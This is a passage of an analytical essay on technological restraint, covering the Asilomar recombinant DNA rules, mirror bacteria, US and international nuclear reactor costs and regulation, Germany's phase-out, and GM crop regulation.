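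Yi suggests that without Asilomar a different team might have won the race to make human insulin, and Riggs recalled that the controversy changed Genentech's plans. But the rules were only part of the reason Genentech won. DNA synthesis was becoming fast anyway, and Genentech was pursuing one product while the university laboratories were training students and studying how genes work. Stern thinks that even if Gilbert had made human insulin at Porton Down, he would have been much further than Genentech from a marketable drug.

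Genentech licensed the process to Lilly, which ran the clinical trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved human insulin in October 1982 after five months, when the average for new drugs was 30.5 months. One of the FDA's reviewers writes in ACSH's *The Anniversary of FDA's Landmark Approval of Genetically Engineered Human Insulin* that his team was ready after four months, but his supervisor worried about seeming to rush. ACSH campaigns against what it regards as excessive regulation, so the anecdote supports its position. Stern attributes the speed to doctors' decades of experience with animal insulin.

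### What the rules changed

The rules delayed the technology only briefly. The 1974 pause lasted seven months and covered two kinds of experiment. Stern puts it at two years by counting up to the 1976 guidelines, but that is too long for most of the field, which the letter calling for the pause never asked to stop. Work on natural human genes waited longest, until NIH began to relax the rules at the end of 1978. Biologists used the interval to develop faster ways to read and make DNA.

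The NIH rules probably delayed insulin for patients little or not at all. As late as 1977 the president of Cetus, a biotechnology firm, predicted that genetically engineered insulin was at least five years away, but Genentech made it the following year. The rules held back research on the natural insulin gene more. Biologists isolated and sequenced the full human gene in late 1979, about a year after NIH started easing the rules.

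Recombinant DNA research shows no lasting fall in volume. Talbot reported in 1983 that scientists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones. A field growing that fast was hardly stunted, although the total doesn't show how much research there would have been without the safety conditions.

The rules had a clearer effect on methods. Most recombinant work in 1983 still used K-12, the strain on which the guidelines' safety system was based, although biologists had favoured it before. The guidelines also gave researchers a reason to choose synthetic genes over natural ones, and Riggs and Itakura's patents on the use of synthetic genes became fundamental to the biotechnology industry. Synthetic genes are well suited to making drugs but poorly suited to studying how human cells control their genes, so the guidelines hindered basic research more than commerce, which nobody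 at Asilomar had intended.

The rules only temporarily affected where the research was done. Two American groups worked in Europe for a few weeks and returned without results. The rules may have had a longer effect on who did the work, because Genentech owed some of its lead to a way around them, and its success drew investors into biotechnology.

The recombinant DNA case is less informative about the inevitability claim than its fame suggests. The people who wrote the rules meant them to be temporary, and NIH relaxed them because evidence of danger did not appear, not because of pressure from a rival, so the short delay is weak support for the claim. The case does show that scientists will hold back from valuable experiments for some months when their peers ask them to, and that a funder can make most of a field work more carefully. It does not show whether either kind of restraint could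 have lasted for decades against a technology that remained both dangerous and profitable.

### Scientists as their own regulators

Some critics have called Asilomar a meeting of interested parties. The people who judged how risky the experiments were wanted to do them, and the organisers left out experts in public health and the environment. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, another of the organisers, all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. Stanford also had a financial interest, having applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, four months after both men signed the letter asking for a pause. Few participants knew about the application.

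During the halt in Cambridge, the city council appointed a review board that included a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, a nurse, an engineer and a community worker. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended essentially the NIH guidelines, with a few additions. The members had no stake in the research, but they had learned about the subject from witnesses and could copy the existing guidelines.

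The organisers deliberately kept the agenda narrow. At the opening session David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and military uses. The committee had also considered Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who proposed discussing eugenics and who should direct research, but did not invite him. Baltimore and Berg reply that the meeting could agree only because it kept to questions that scientists could answer, and that the same method would fail for embryo research, where the dispute is moral. That is a fair defence of the meeting, but it also limits where the model can be used. The narrow agenda had a practical drawback too. Marken, in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, observes that the Asilomar approach equated containment with safety, which does not help with organisms meant for release, such as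 genetically modified crops.

Other scientists made the opposite complaint, that the exercise was an overreaction. The hazards turned out to be almost non-existent. Grace answers that a small chance of a catastrophe can justify precautions even if it never happens, and she reports that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. Twenty years later, Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, valued the conference chiefly for opening a public debate on science policy.

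Grace also asks whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. If a dangerous organism escaped about once a month, containment that halved the chance of escape would halve the harm from an organism that caused a day of stomach ache. If the organism could destroy civilisation, the same containment would delay the disaster by about a month. The disabled bacteria also turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. Grace concludes that the guidelines would have helped somewhat, but she doubts that the scientists would have shut down a large part of their field on suspicion alone, because they wanted so much to avoid outside regulation and get on with their work. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) is more favourable and treats Asilomar as a success in governing an uncertain risk. Both assessments can be right, because the scientists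 handled the uncertainty well but their precautions were never tested against a real danger.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists have since used the same method against mirror-image bacteria, a hazard that does not yet exist. All known organisms have proteins made of left-handed amino acids and DNA containing right-handed sugars. A mirror-image bacterium would have both reversed. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect such a cell, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, argued in *Science* that nobody should build one unless there was strong evidence that it would be safe. They asked funders not to support the work.

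As in 1974, the people closest to the research raised the alarm, and they relied on their colleagues' cooperation and on the control of grants. But Berg's committee asked for a pause until scientists could work out suitable containment, while the 2024 group wanted nobody to make the organism. Its members had much more time, since they thought mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away. The request is easy to honour for now, because no laboratory has to give up an experiment it could run this year. The group did not ask anyone to stop making individual mirror-image molecules, some of which are promising as drugs.

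## Licensing and changing safety rules: nuclear power

Biologists working under the NIH guidelines knew the rules before they started an experiment, and NIH relaxed those rules over time. By contrast, American electric utilities that ordered nuclear reactors in the 1960s and 1970s faced safety rules that regulators kept adding to during construction. A utility needed one federal permit to build a plant and a separate licence to run it, so the plant had to meet the rules in force when construction ended. The Atomic Energy Commission issued both until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its licensing work.

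According to the White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025), the US government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that utilities later completed. Utilities have since begun and finished only two more, units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), one of the research group's case studies of valuable technologies that people declined to pursue, describes the result as close to a moratorium. No federal law forbade new reactors, but they became too expensive to build, and people dispute how far the safety rules were to blame.

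### How a new rule raises the cost of a half-built plant

*Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, by the policy scholar Roger Pielke, cites a count of the regulators' guides to acceptable design and construction, which rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new guides to plants already under construction, and crews sometimes had to tear out and redo finished work. A 1971 court ruling over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland led the Atomic Energy Commission to revise its regulations, and the revision affected 88 reactors that were then between application and operation.

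When a designer revises a drawing, the factory making the part stops and waits, the crew on site has nothing to install, and the owner pays all of them for the lost hours. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a designer's mistake setting off this sequence, but a new regulation does the same.

The owner also pays interest for longer, because a utility borrows to build and earns nothing from the plant until it runs. If the utility spends a construction budget C at a steady rate over T years and borrows at a yearly interest rate r, the finished plant costs roughly

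total = C × (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

where e is about 2.718. With a budget of $1 billion, five years of work and 5% interest, the total is about $1.14 billion. If the work takes 12 years, the total rises to $1.37 billion. If the work takes five years but the interest rate is 12%, the total is again $1.37 billion, because only the product of r and T matters. With 12 years and 12% together it is $2.24 billion. Slow construction and dear money thus do far more damage in combination than either does alone, and American utilities had both. Interest made up about 35% of the cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun a decade later, according to federal figures that Eash-Gates and colleagues cite. To keep interest rates out of their comparisons, researchers usually work with the "overnight" cost, meaning what a plant would cost if crews could build it in a single night.

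On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident caused no known deaths, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded with new requirements. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. Those that were finished had a median overnight cost (the cost excluding interest) 2.8 times that of reactors completed before the accident, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Physical rework and redesign need not explain the whole difference in cost, because overnight costs also include the wages of idle crews, and most of the plants caught by the accident had started later than the others, when costs were already climbing. Pielke therefore goes too far in inferring from the exclusion of interest that the difference must come from rework and redesign.

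Builders stop gaining experience when utilities stop ordering plants. By the time work began on the new Vogtle units, about 30 years had passed since the American industry had started a plant that it later finished. The Department of Energy later blamed some of the overruns at Vogtle on inexperienced workers, unfinished engineering, late deliveries and components that failed their tests 40 to 80% of the time. The two units cost about $35 billion, though the second was cheaper to build than the first.

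### How much of the rise was due to regulation

Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated a negative learning rate, with overnight costs rising roughly tenfold over three doublings of capacity. This is an average across 107 plants of many designs, so some designs could still have become cheaper with repetition. To check, they separately examined the four standard designs that had each passed eight gigawatts of installed capacity. Under an international industry guideline, costs are assumed to fall by 6% per doubling beyond that point. Costs rose for all four designs, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

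In a comparison of the accounts for a plant with the same Westinghouse reactor in 1976 and 1987, indirect costs made up 72% of the increase. These pay for engineering offices, supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, as opposed to the materials and labour that go into the plant itself. Regulation caused only part of the increase in indirect costs. The federal cost database's 1988 explanation of the rise listed the rapid growth of safety rules, the reactions of owners and designers to those rules, inflexible quality checks, and managers preoccupied with inspectors. But it also listed construction that began before engineers had finished enough of the design, which is a management failure even if changing rules make it worse.

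The researchers could study the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor, more closely because its simple shape let them work out the quantities of material from published drawings. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Until 1987 the design stayed the same, and the cost rose because productivity fell by about 40% for steelworkers and 50% for concrete workers. After 1987 Westinghouse changed the design so that air could flow naturally between the steel vessel and the concrete around it, which cools the reactor in an emergency with less need for an operator to act. The two layers could no longer brace each other, so the steel had to be five times as thick. The period after 1987 accounted for 80% of the total cost increase.

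Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about a third of the increase in the building's cost to safety checks interfering with work on site, about 30% to research and design, and most of the rest to worsening performance from causes such as low morale and missing tools. Safety rules probably contributed to the redesign and low morale too, so a third is a minimum for regulation's share. But the building's direct costs were only 3 to 4% of the plant's total in 1976 and 1987, and nobody has done the same analysis for a whole plant. The evidence does not support AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which attributes a tenfold increase in construction costs to American safety oversight. That is roughly the whole rise, which leaves no room for other causes.

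### Other explanations

Management made a large difference even under the same rules. Forsyth and colleagues compared two federal cost models for a reactor of the same size entering service in 1987, one based on the better-run projects and the other on the median. The better-run plant took 72 months and had an overnight cost of $1.46 billion, while the median plant took 98 months and cost $2.53 billion, or 74% more. Using a model, they attributed 41% of the gap, including interest, to designers and managers, 26% to construction subcontractors, 22% to the regulator and 11% to equipment suppliers.

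Those shares depend heavily on assumptions. The model attributes to the regulator all the rework that results from incomplete designs, which probably overstates the regulator's part, and uses an interest rate of 4%, far below what utilities paid in the 1980s. It also misses any cost that the rules imposed on both plants, since it measures only the difference between them. But the raw gap does not depend on the model, and other evidence also points to poor management. Interviews with craft workers at the time showed that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because materials or tools had not arrived, work areas were overcrowded or crews were in each other's way. Federal analysts found that overnight costs were 35% lower where the owner managed construction itself.

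American utilities also bought reactors from four competing manufacturers, in dozens of variants. One reader of Pielke's article, who claims to have been an NRC project manager, recalls that some utilities wanted a red light in the control room to mean "closed" while others wanted it to mean "abnormal". Standardisation can lower costs. Benson (2019), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, cites research showing that costs fell by about 10% per doubling when the same firm built the same design. This does not quite contradict the finding that all four standard American designs became more expensive, because plants with the same reactor model often differed in everything around it, and different firms built them.

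Slower growth in electricity demand explains the missing orders better than it explains the rising costs. After the 1973 oil crisis, Americans' electricity use grew more slowly than utilities had planned for, which left utilities with less reason to order plants. New orders were falling before the Three Mile Island accident and had stopped by 1979, so the accident cannot have caused the decline, though it may have prevented a recovery.

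Costs were already rising before the accident. They seem to have fallen in the usual way until about 1970, then started rising while utilities were ordering much larger reactors. Critics of nuclear power use this to argue that the industry caused its own troubles. But regulators were also issuing many more guides in those years, so regulation may have started the rise even though the accident did not.

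Differences in state politics offer a more useful comparison, because coal plants can serve as a control group. Among American plants begun in the 1960s and 1970s, Benson found that nuclear plants cost more in states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. Many leading environmentalists at the time preferred coal to nuclear power. The federal government had sole authority over nuclear safety, but states found other ways to intervene. California banned new reactors in the 1970s, saying that storing spent fuel might cost too much, and state agencies had many chances to intervene at the Diablo Canyon plant, which opened about ten years late. Benson's result is a correlation, and states with strong environmental movements may have differed in other ways, but a general rise in construction costs would have affected coal plants too.

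### Reactors in other countries

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. Costs rose far more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and in some countries and periods they fell. They concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to get more expensive. If it did, costs should have risen everywhere. Pielke summarises their data and adds newer figures for China. All the costs below are overnight costs per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars.

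| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about $1,000 (1960s) | up to nearly $11,000 (finished after 1979) | 40–60 months, later 150–200 |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 (begun up to the late 1970s) | $2,200–5,700 (begun from the 1980s to 2004) | about 48 months on average |
| South Korea | about $3,500 (begun 1972) | $1,690 (begun 1997); $1,762–2,061 (begun 2008–13) | 50–58 months, later 72–79 |
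| China | about $5,180 (begun 1987) | about $1,300 (most recent) | not given |

France built its first large series of identical reactors in 65 to 90 months each, and costs rose only modestly until it moved to bigger, more complex designs.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accused Lovering's group of selecting data to suit its case and including misleading early demonstration reactors. They also objected that overnight costs exclude interest and that the French figures had problems. Neither side was neutral. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which promotes nuclear power, and Grubler had earlier published a study of the French programme that reported that costs rose with experience. Better French data later showed that his figures for the last reactors were too high.

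The objection about interest is correct, but adding interest would widen the gap between the United States and the rest, because American plants took the longest to build. The objection about demonstration reactors matters more for Japan. Its first reactor, a 10-megawatt plant begun in 1960, cost about $12,400 per kilowatt, so a series that starts there shows costs falling. Excluding that plant, Japanese costs roughly doubled between the 1970s and the last plants. South Korea's cost decline doesn't depend on a demonstration plant, but Eash-Gates and colleagues point out that independent auditors have not verified most of the figures for South Korea, Japan or China. The comparison still shows that a rise on the American scale was avoidable.

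It is much harder to say which difference between the countries mattered. South Korea chose a standard design in 1984 and had one state-owned utility build it repeatedly. China replaced imported parts with domestic ones at about half the price. Japan's government routinely paid off local opponents, including town governments, farmers and fishermen. France's government committed the country to nuclear power without a parliamentary debate. All these countries concentrated decisions in a few hands and tended to keep their requirements steadier during construction, and a comparison of so few countries cannot separate the effects of those two advantages. After South Korea gave local governments more power, a county delayed two reactors in the mid-1990s by cancelling their construction permits.

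Whatever mix of causes produced the American slump, reactor construction has moved to other countries more than it has stopped. Chinese nuclear generation has grown by almost 800% in two decades, from a very low base, and at the current rate of building China may overtake American capacity within ten years.

### Germany's decision to close working reactors

Germany's restraint was more deliberate than America's. Protests at a proposed plant in Wyhl in the 1970s grew into a national movement and helped create the Green Party, and no new reactor construction began after 1982. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens decided on a slow phase-out, which Angela Merkel's government reversed. After an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011, the same government ordered all of Germany's reactors to close by 2022. The last ones shut in April 2023, after a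 short delay caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Closing a finished reactor is an unusually clean test because the owner has already paid for construction, so disputes over building costs don't affect the result. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly records of power plant operations to estimate how the system would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. They put the cost to society at €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. They conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

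The estimate depends on the method. An earlier version of the study, which the AI Impacts case study relies on, gave about $12 billion a year. In both versions, coal replaces much of the nuclear power and the deaths outweigh the other costs. The decision also shows how quickly a government can abandon a mature technology when voters want it to. German ministers acted within months of an accident on the other side of the world, caused by a type of natural disaster that Germany hardly faces.

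### Were substitutes the reason?

Much of the record supports the claim by Barnett and colleagues that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had substitutes at a similar cost. France expanded nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis because it had little oil of its own, and it now gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Germany and the United States had plenty of coal. Japan shut all its reactors after Fukushima but later restarted some, as one would expect of a country that has to import its fuel.

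AI Impacts estimated what the United States would gain if it replaced a fifth of its electricity with nuclear power under a less costly regulatory regime. Switching from coal would save about $16 billion a year in direct costs, while switching from gas would save almost nothing. The health benefits are proportionally much larger. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mainly through air pollution, gas about 3 and nuclear power about 0.03, so the switch would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year if it replaced coal and 2,000 if it replaced gas. The savings estimate is shaky because it assumes that American builders could match South Korean costs, and regulation is only one reason they do not. The estimate of deaths prevented depends much less on that assumption.

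For a utility choosing a power plant, then, gas was a close substitute for nuclear power, but it was a worse one for the public, and coal was far worse. Few of the people who would have lived longer with nuclear power knew it, and no company could charge them for the benefit. Regulators had little reason to speak for them, because, as AI Impacts observes, officials take the blame when something they approved goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well. Restraint on nuclear power lasted because the buyers who made the decisions could get electricity from other sources, even though society as a whole was much worse off.

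Using substitutes to explain the outcome is also partly circular, because rules that slowed construction raised the price of nuclear power and made coal and gas look like better alternatives. The comparison is fairest when utilities were deciding what to build. In the 1960s, before most of the rules existed, American utilities already regarded a reactor as another way to boil water, which supports Barnett and colleagues. By the 1980s the rules had caused part of the cost gap, so it was no longer possible to tell from prices whether nuclear power lacked cheap alternatives.

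Italy is harder for them to explain. It imports most of its fuel, yet after Chernobyl 70 to 80% of voters in a 1987 referendum backed the anti-nuclear side, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later pro-nuclear government called this a mistake that had cost over €50 billion and planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011, after Fukushima.

### The attempt to reverse course

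American policy has changed sharply since 2024, when Congress passed the ADVANCE Act to speed up reactor licensing. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One of them calls for construction to start on ten large reactors by 2030, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which supports nuclear power. *Executive Order 14300* gives the NRC 18 months to decide whether a company may build and operate a new reactor, and one year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. It also directs the agency to set strict limits on when it can demand design changes during construction, and to reconsider two principles behind its radiation limits: that any dose, however small, adds to the risk of cancer, and that operators should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable".

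The NRC has spent much of 2026 rewriting its rules. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of licensing, which Patel thought might be the most consequential in a generation (*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). In October it finished a rule that lets companies support their applications with test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorised. Another rule that month changed the hearings in which opponents can contest an application, which often took years. *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that most should now take about a year, partly because they will run alongside the staff's technical review instead of after it. In November the agency narrowed the work of its independent committee of safety experts to new designs and the most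 important safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

Most of these changes shorten the time before construction, when a utility has borrowed little and delay costs little. The limit on design changes during construction addresses the problems of the 1970s much more directly. Vogtle suggests that licensing reform can do little alone. Its owners built the new units under the single construction and operating licence that the NRC had introduced to replace the old two-stage process, but the units still cost about $35 billion. Regulation was partly responsible, since the owners and contractors fought over $800 million in costs from late approvals, but so were incomplete engineering and an inexperienced workforce. Building a run of identical reactors might address those problems. The Department of Energy thinks this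 would take orders for at least five to ten reactors of one design, so the target of ten large reactors could be enough if utilities agree on what to build.

Critics think the government is giving up too much safety for speed. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, argues that the rush to power AI is undermining nuclear regulation and defends the radiation principles that the order questions. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* welcomes many of the changes but asks for safeguards and for the NRC to publish how its commissioners vote. If the public came to distrust the agency, an accident could bring back the sudden rule changes that the reforms are meant to prevent.

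Technology companies now want large amounts of power at all hours for their data centres, and some will pay for reactors to get it. Amazon has agreed to invest in small reactors, and Constellation Energy plans to reopen the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island and sell its entire output to Microsoft, according to C3 News Mag. This demand weakens the restraint, as Barnett and colleagues would predict, because substitutes matter less to customers who need power quickly. But data centres also give new grounds for the kind of local opposition that delayed Diablo Canyon. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that towns near the plants will carry the risks while gaining few direct economic benefits, and that public opposition could obstruct the plans within a few years. Japan dealt with the same problem by paying the towns near its plants.

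## Approval before sale: genetically modified crops

Developers usually make genetically modified (GM) crops with recombinant DNA, by inserting a gene from another species. They need approval once for each new genetic change, and farmers can then sow the seed on as many fields as they like, whereas a utility had to satisfy the nuclear regulator again for every plant it built. Approval is therefore a fixed cost, which is much easier to recover from sales of maize seed than of vegetable seed. GM crops also allow a better comparison of regulations than reactors do, because the United States and the European Union (EU) could buy much the same seeds from the same companies in the 1990s but wrote very different rules for them.

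### Two rulebooks

In June 1986 the White House published its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, based on the view that existing laws were enough. Agencies were to regulate products according to their characteristics and intended use, regardless of how they were made. The Environmental Protection Agency, which already regulated insecticides, took on plants that make their own. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) checked whether a plant could become a pest, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dealt with food. In 1992 the FDA decided to treat GM food much like any other food and let developers consult it voluntarily before sale.

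In practice, whether USDA regulated a crop depended on how it was made. The agency's powers covered plant pests, so it claimed authority over crops whose developers had used DNA from one, typically *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that carries genes into plant cells. In 2011 USDA concluded that it had no power to regulate a herbicide-tolerant bluegrass from the lawn-care company Scotts. Scotts had used no pest DNA and had made the grass with a gene gun, which shoots DNA into cells on metal particles.

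In the EU, whether an organism needed approval depended on how it was made. Under a 1990 directive, replaced by a stricter one in 2001, anyone who wanted to release an organism with DNA altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination needed authorisation first. The developer had to submit a risk assessment, and member states voted on the application. Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops* places most countries between these two models.

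### The European halt and the trade dispute

In April 1998 the EU authorised MON810, a maize from the American company Monsanto. It contains a bacterial gene for a protein that kills the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels into the stalk. Authorisations stopped that October, though no law required it. In June 1999 France, Italy, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products, and they had enough votes to do it. European governments had recently mishandled "mad cow disease", which left the public with little faith in official assurances about food.

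The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in May 2003. American officials put their country's lost maize sales at about $300 million a year. In 2006 the WTO panel found that the EU had caused "undue delay" in handling applications, and that six member states had banned approved crops without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe or object to requiring approval before sale, and its ruling could not make ministers vote for a crop or farmers plant it. The EU had already ended its halt on approvals in May 2004 by authorising imports of a GM sweetcorn.

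New labelling and traceability rules applied from April 2004. Food made from a GM crop had to carry a label unless the GM material was there by accident and made up no more than 0.9% of the ingredient. Companies had to record whom they bought GM material from and whom they sold it to. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed needed no label.

In 2015 the EU allowed member states to prohibit cultivation on grounds other than safety. Nineteen of them had all or part of their territory excluded from the authorisation for MON810, according to *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026), a review by Anses, the French food safety agency. Supporters of the opt-out hoped that governments would stop blocking crops for everyone once they could refuse them at home. MON810 is still the only GM crop that farmers may grow in the EU.

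### Where farmers grow GM crops

American farmers began planting GM versions of the major field crops in 1996. Herbicide-tolerant soya rose from 17% of US soya area in 1997 to 68% in 2001, according to UkrAgroConsult's *GE seed use in US sees uptick*. The latest US figures come from USDA's *Acreage* (2026), a survey of farmers, and the EU figure comes from Anses.

| Place | GM crops | Extent |
|---|---|---|
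| United States | mainly maize, soya and cotton | 92% of maize, 95% of soya and 94% of upland cotton (2026) |
| Brazil | mainly soya and maize | 70 million hectares (2025) |
| India | cotton | 11.6 million hectares (2018) |
| China | cotton, and recently maize and soya | about 3.3 million hectares of maize, 7% of the crop (2025) |
| European Union | one type of maize | 70,317 hectares (2024) |

The world grew a record 216 million hectares of GM crops in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*, which is also the source for Brazil. The EU grows about one in every 3,000 of those hectares, and the United States grows roughly 500 times as much GM maize as the EU. India's GM crop area shrank by 7.1% in 2024, according to Seed World's *Adoption Record* (2025), but ISAAA (2026), which promotes biotechnology in farming, still ranked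 India fourth in the world for that year.

China is changing fastest. It long allowed GM cotton but not GM staples. It has now moved from what Qin and Merel (2026), in *From Trials to Commercialization*, call "prudent pilots" to growing GM maize and soya nationwide. The table's maize estimate comes from an analyst quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *China leads Asia in its slow embrace of genetically modified crops* (2026), who says that China now treats biotechnology as a matter of national security and wants to import less. Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition predicts this kind of pressure, although the pressure took more than two decades to overcome the government's caution.

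Europe and China both bought GM crops from abroad while keeping most of them out of their own fields. Spanish livestock eat GM soya from the United States, Brazil and Argentina, according to the USDA report *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero 2025). About 60% of Brazil's soya goes to China, according to the French campaign group Inf'OGM, and nearly all of it is GM. European rules strongly affected where farmers grew the crops but had much less effect on whether European animals ate them.

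### Shoppers, supermarkets and the label

Some GM foods failed after regulators had approved them. From 1996 two British supermarket chains sold a clearly labelled GM tomato paste, which was cheaper than the ordinary kind and popular with shoppers. After a scientist claimed on television in 1998 that GM potatoes had harmed rats, newspapers turned against GM food and the shops withdrew the paste. In the United States, Monsanto stopped selling a potato that resisted the Colorado beetle in 2001, after McDonald's and other large buyers decided to avoid GM potatoes. Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat in 2004 because American and Canadian growers feared that Japan and Europe would stop buying their grain.

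Shoppers may be less hostile than retailers assume. *Do Consumers Really Refuse to Buy Genetically Modified Food?* (Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux, 2004) describes an experiment in France in which people bid real money for food. About 35% would not buy the GM product at any price, 42% would buy it if it was cheap enough, and 23% did not mind. A supermarket that stocks only one brand of biscuit still has good reason to choose one without GM ingredients, since the 35% will not buy a GM biscuit and the others will accept either kind.

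The label and the boycott therefore worked together. Guerrero reports that most Spanish food manufacturers removed GM ingredients to avoid labeling them, even though Spaniards worry more about pesticide residues than about GM food. Shoppers needed the label to tell the products apart, and it would have cost manufacturers little if shoppers had not been hostile to GM food.

The effect of the rules on farmers is easier to see in Eastern Europe. Romania grew GM soya until it joined the EU in 2007, when the crop became illegal because the EU had not authorised it for cultivation. Romanian farmers could still plant MON810 maize, but they stopped in 2015, mainly because of the rules on segregation and traceability, according to USDA's *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (2025). In Spain, where MON810 has been legal since 1998, farmers plant it mostly in the Ebro valley,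 where the corn borer is a constant problem. Farmers elsewhere have little use for it. Most of European farmers' losses therefore came from the crops the EU never approved for planting, and much less came from the bans on MON810.

### Caution among African exporters

During the southern African food crisis of 2002, Zambia refused American food aid that contained GM maize, even if it was milled into flour. Zimbabwe, Malawi and Mozambique wanted the grain milled first so that nobody could plant it. Officials worried that GM maize was unsafe, and that it would mix with local varieties and reduce their countries' sales in Europe.

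Robert Paarlberg argued in *Starved for Science* (2008) that Europe spread its caution about GM crops to Africa through several channels besides trade. European aid donors and campaign groups advised African governments, and a United Nations programme helped them write biosafety laws that resembled Europe's. The fear of losing exports to Europe was largely misplaced, since Africa's main farm exports there were crops such as coffee, cocoa and tea, which had no GM versions on the market.

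Anderson and Jackson (2005) modelled the trade-off in *Some Implications of GM Food Technology Policies for Sub-Saharan Africa*. They found that Africa could gain a lot from GM crops, that the European halt reduced those gains only slightly, and that an African country that banned GM imports to protect its European sales would lose far more than it gained. These findings depend on how much GM seed would raise African yields, which nobody knew at the time. Even if the findings were right, a finance minister would probably worry more about having to explain a rejected shipment than about losing gains spread over millions of small farmers.

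Other African decisions had different causes. Kenya banned GM imports in 2012 after a French study linked GM maize to tumours in rats. The journal retracted the study a year later, but the ban lasted until 2022. Burkina Faso gave up GM cotton from about 2016 because the fibres were too short to fetch a good price. Ghana has recently begun growing GM cowpea, a crop West Africans grow mostly for their own consumption, and several other African countries are introducing GM maize.

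### How approval costs shaped the crops

Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford (2007) asked companies what it cost to get a new type of GM maize through regulation, and reported a range of roughly $6 million to $15 million in *Compliance Costs for Regulatory Approval of New Biotech Crops*. In a 2011 survey by the consultancy Phillips McDougall, six large developers reported spending an average of $136 million and 13 years on each new trait, with about $35 million of that money going to regulation. An industry group paid for the survey and the companies reported their own costs, so the regulatory figure may be too high.

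The effect of a fixed cost depends on the area over which a company can spread it. If approval costs F and farmers plant the crop on A hectares for n years, then, ignoring interest,

cost per hectare per year = F / (A × n)

American farmers planted about 38.6 million hectares of maize and 353,000 hectares of potatoes in 2026. If every farmer bought the seed, a $35 million approval spread over ten years would cost 9 cents per hectare per year for maize and about $9.90 for potatoes. A potato grower could afford that, and American sugar beet, which covers only slightly more land than potatoes, is almost entirely GM. But for Hawaii's papaya, which covers about a thousand hectares, the same approval would cost $3,500 per hectare per year. Public scientists did develop a virus-resistant GM papaya that saved the Hawaiian industry in the late 1990s, but regulators required less data then.

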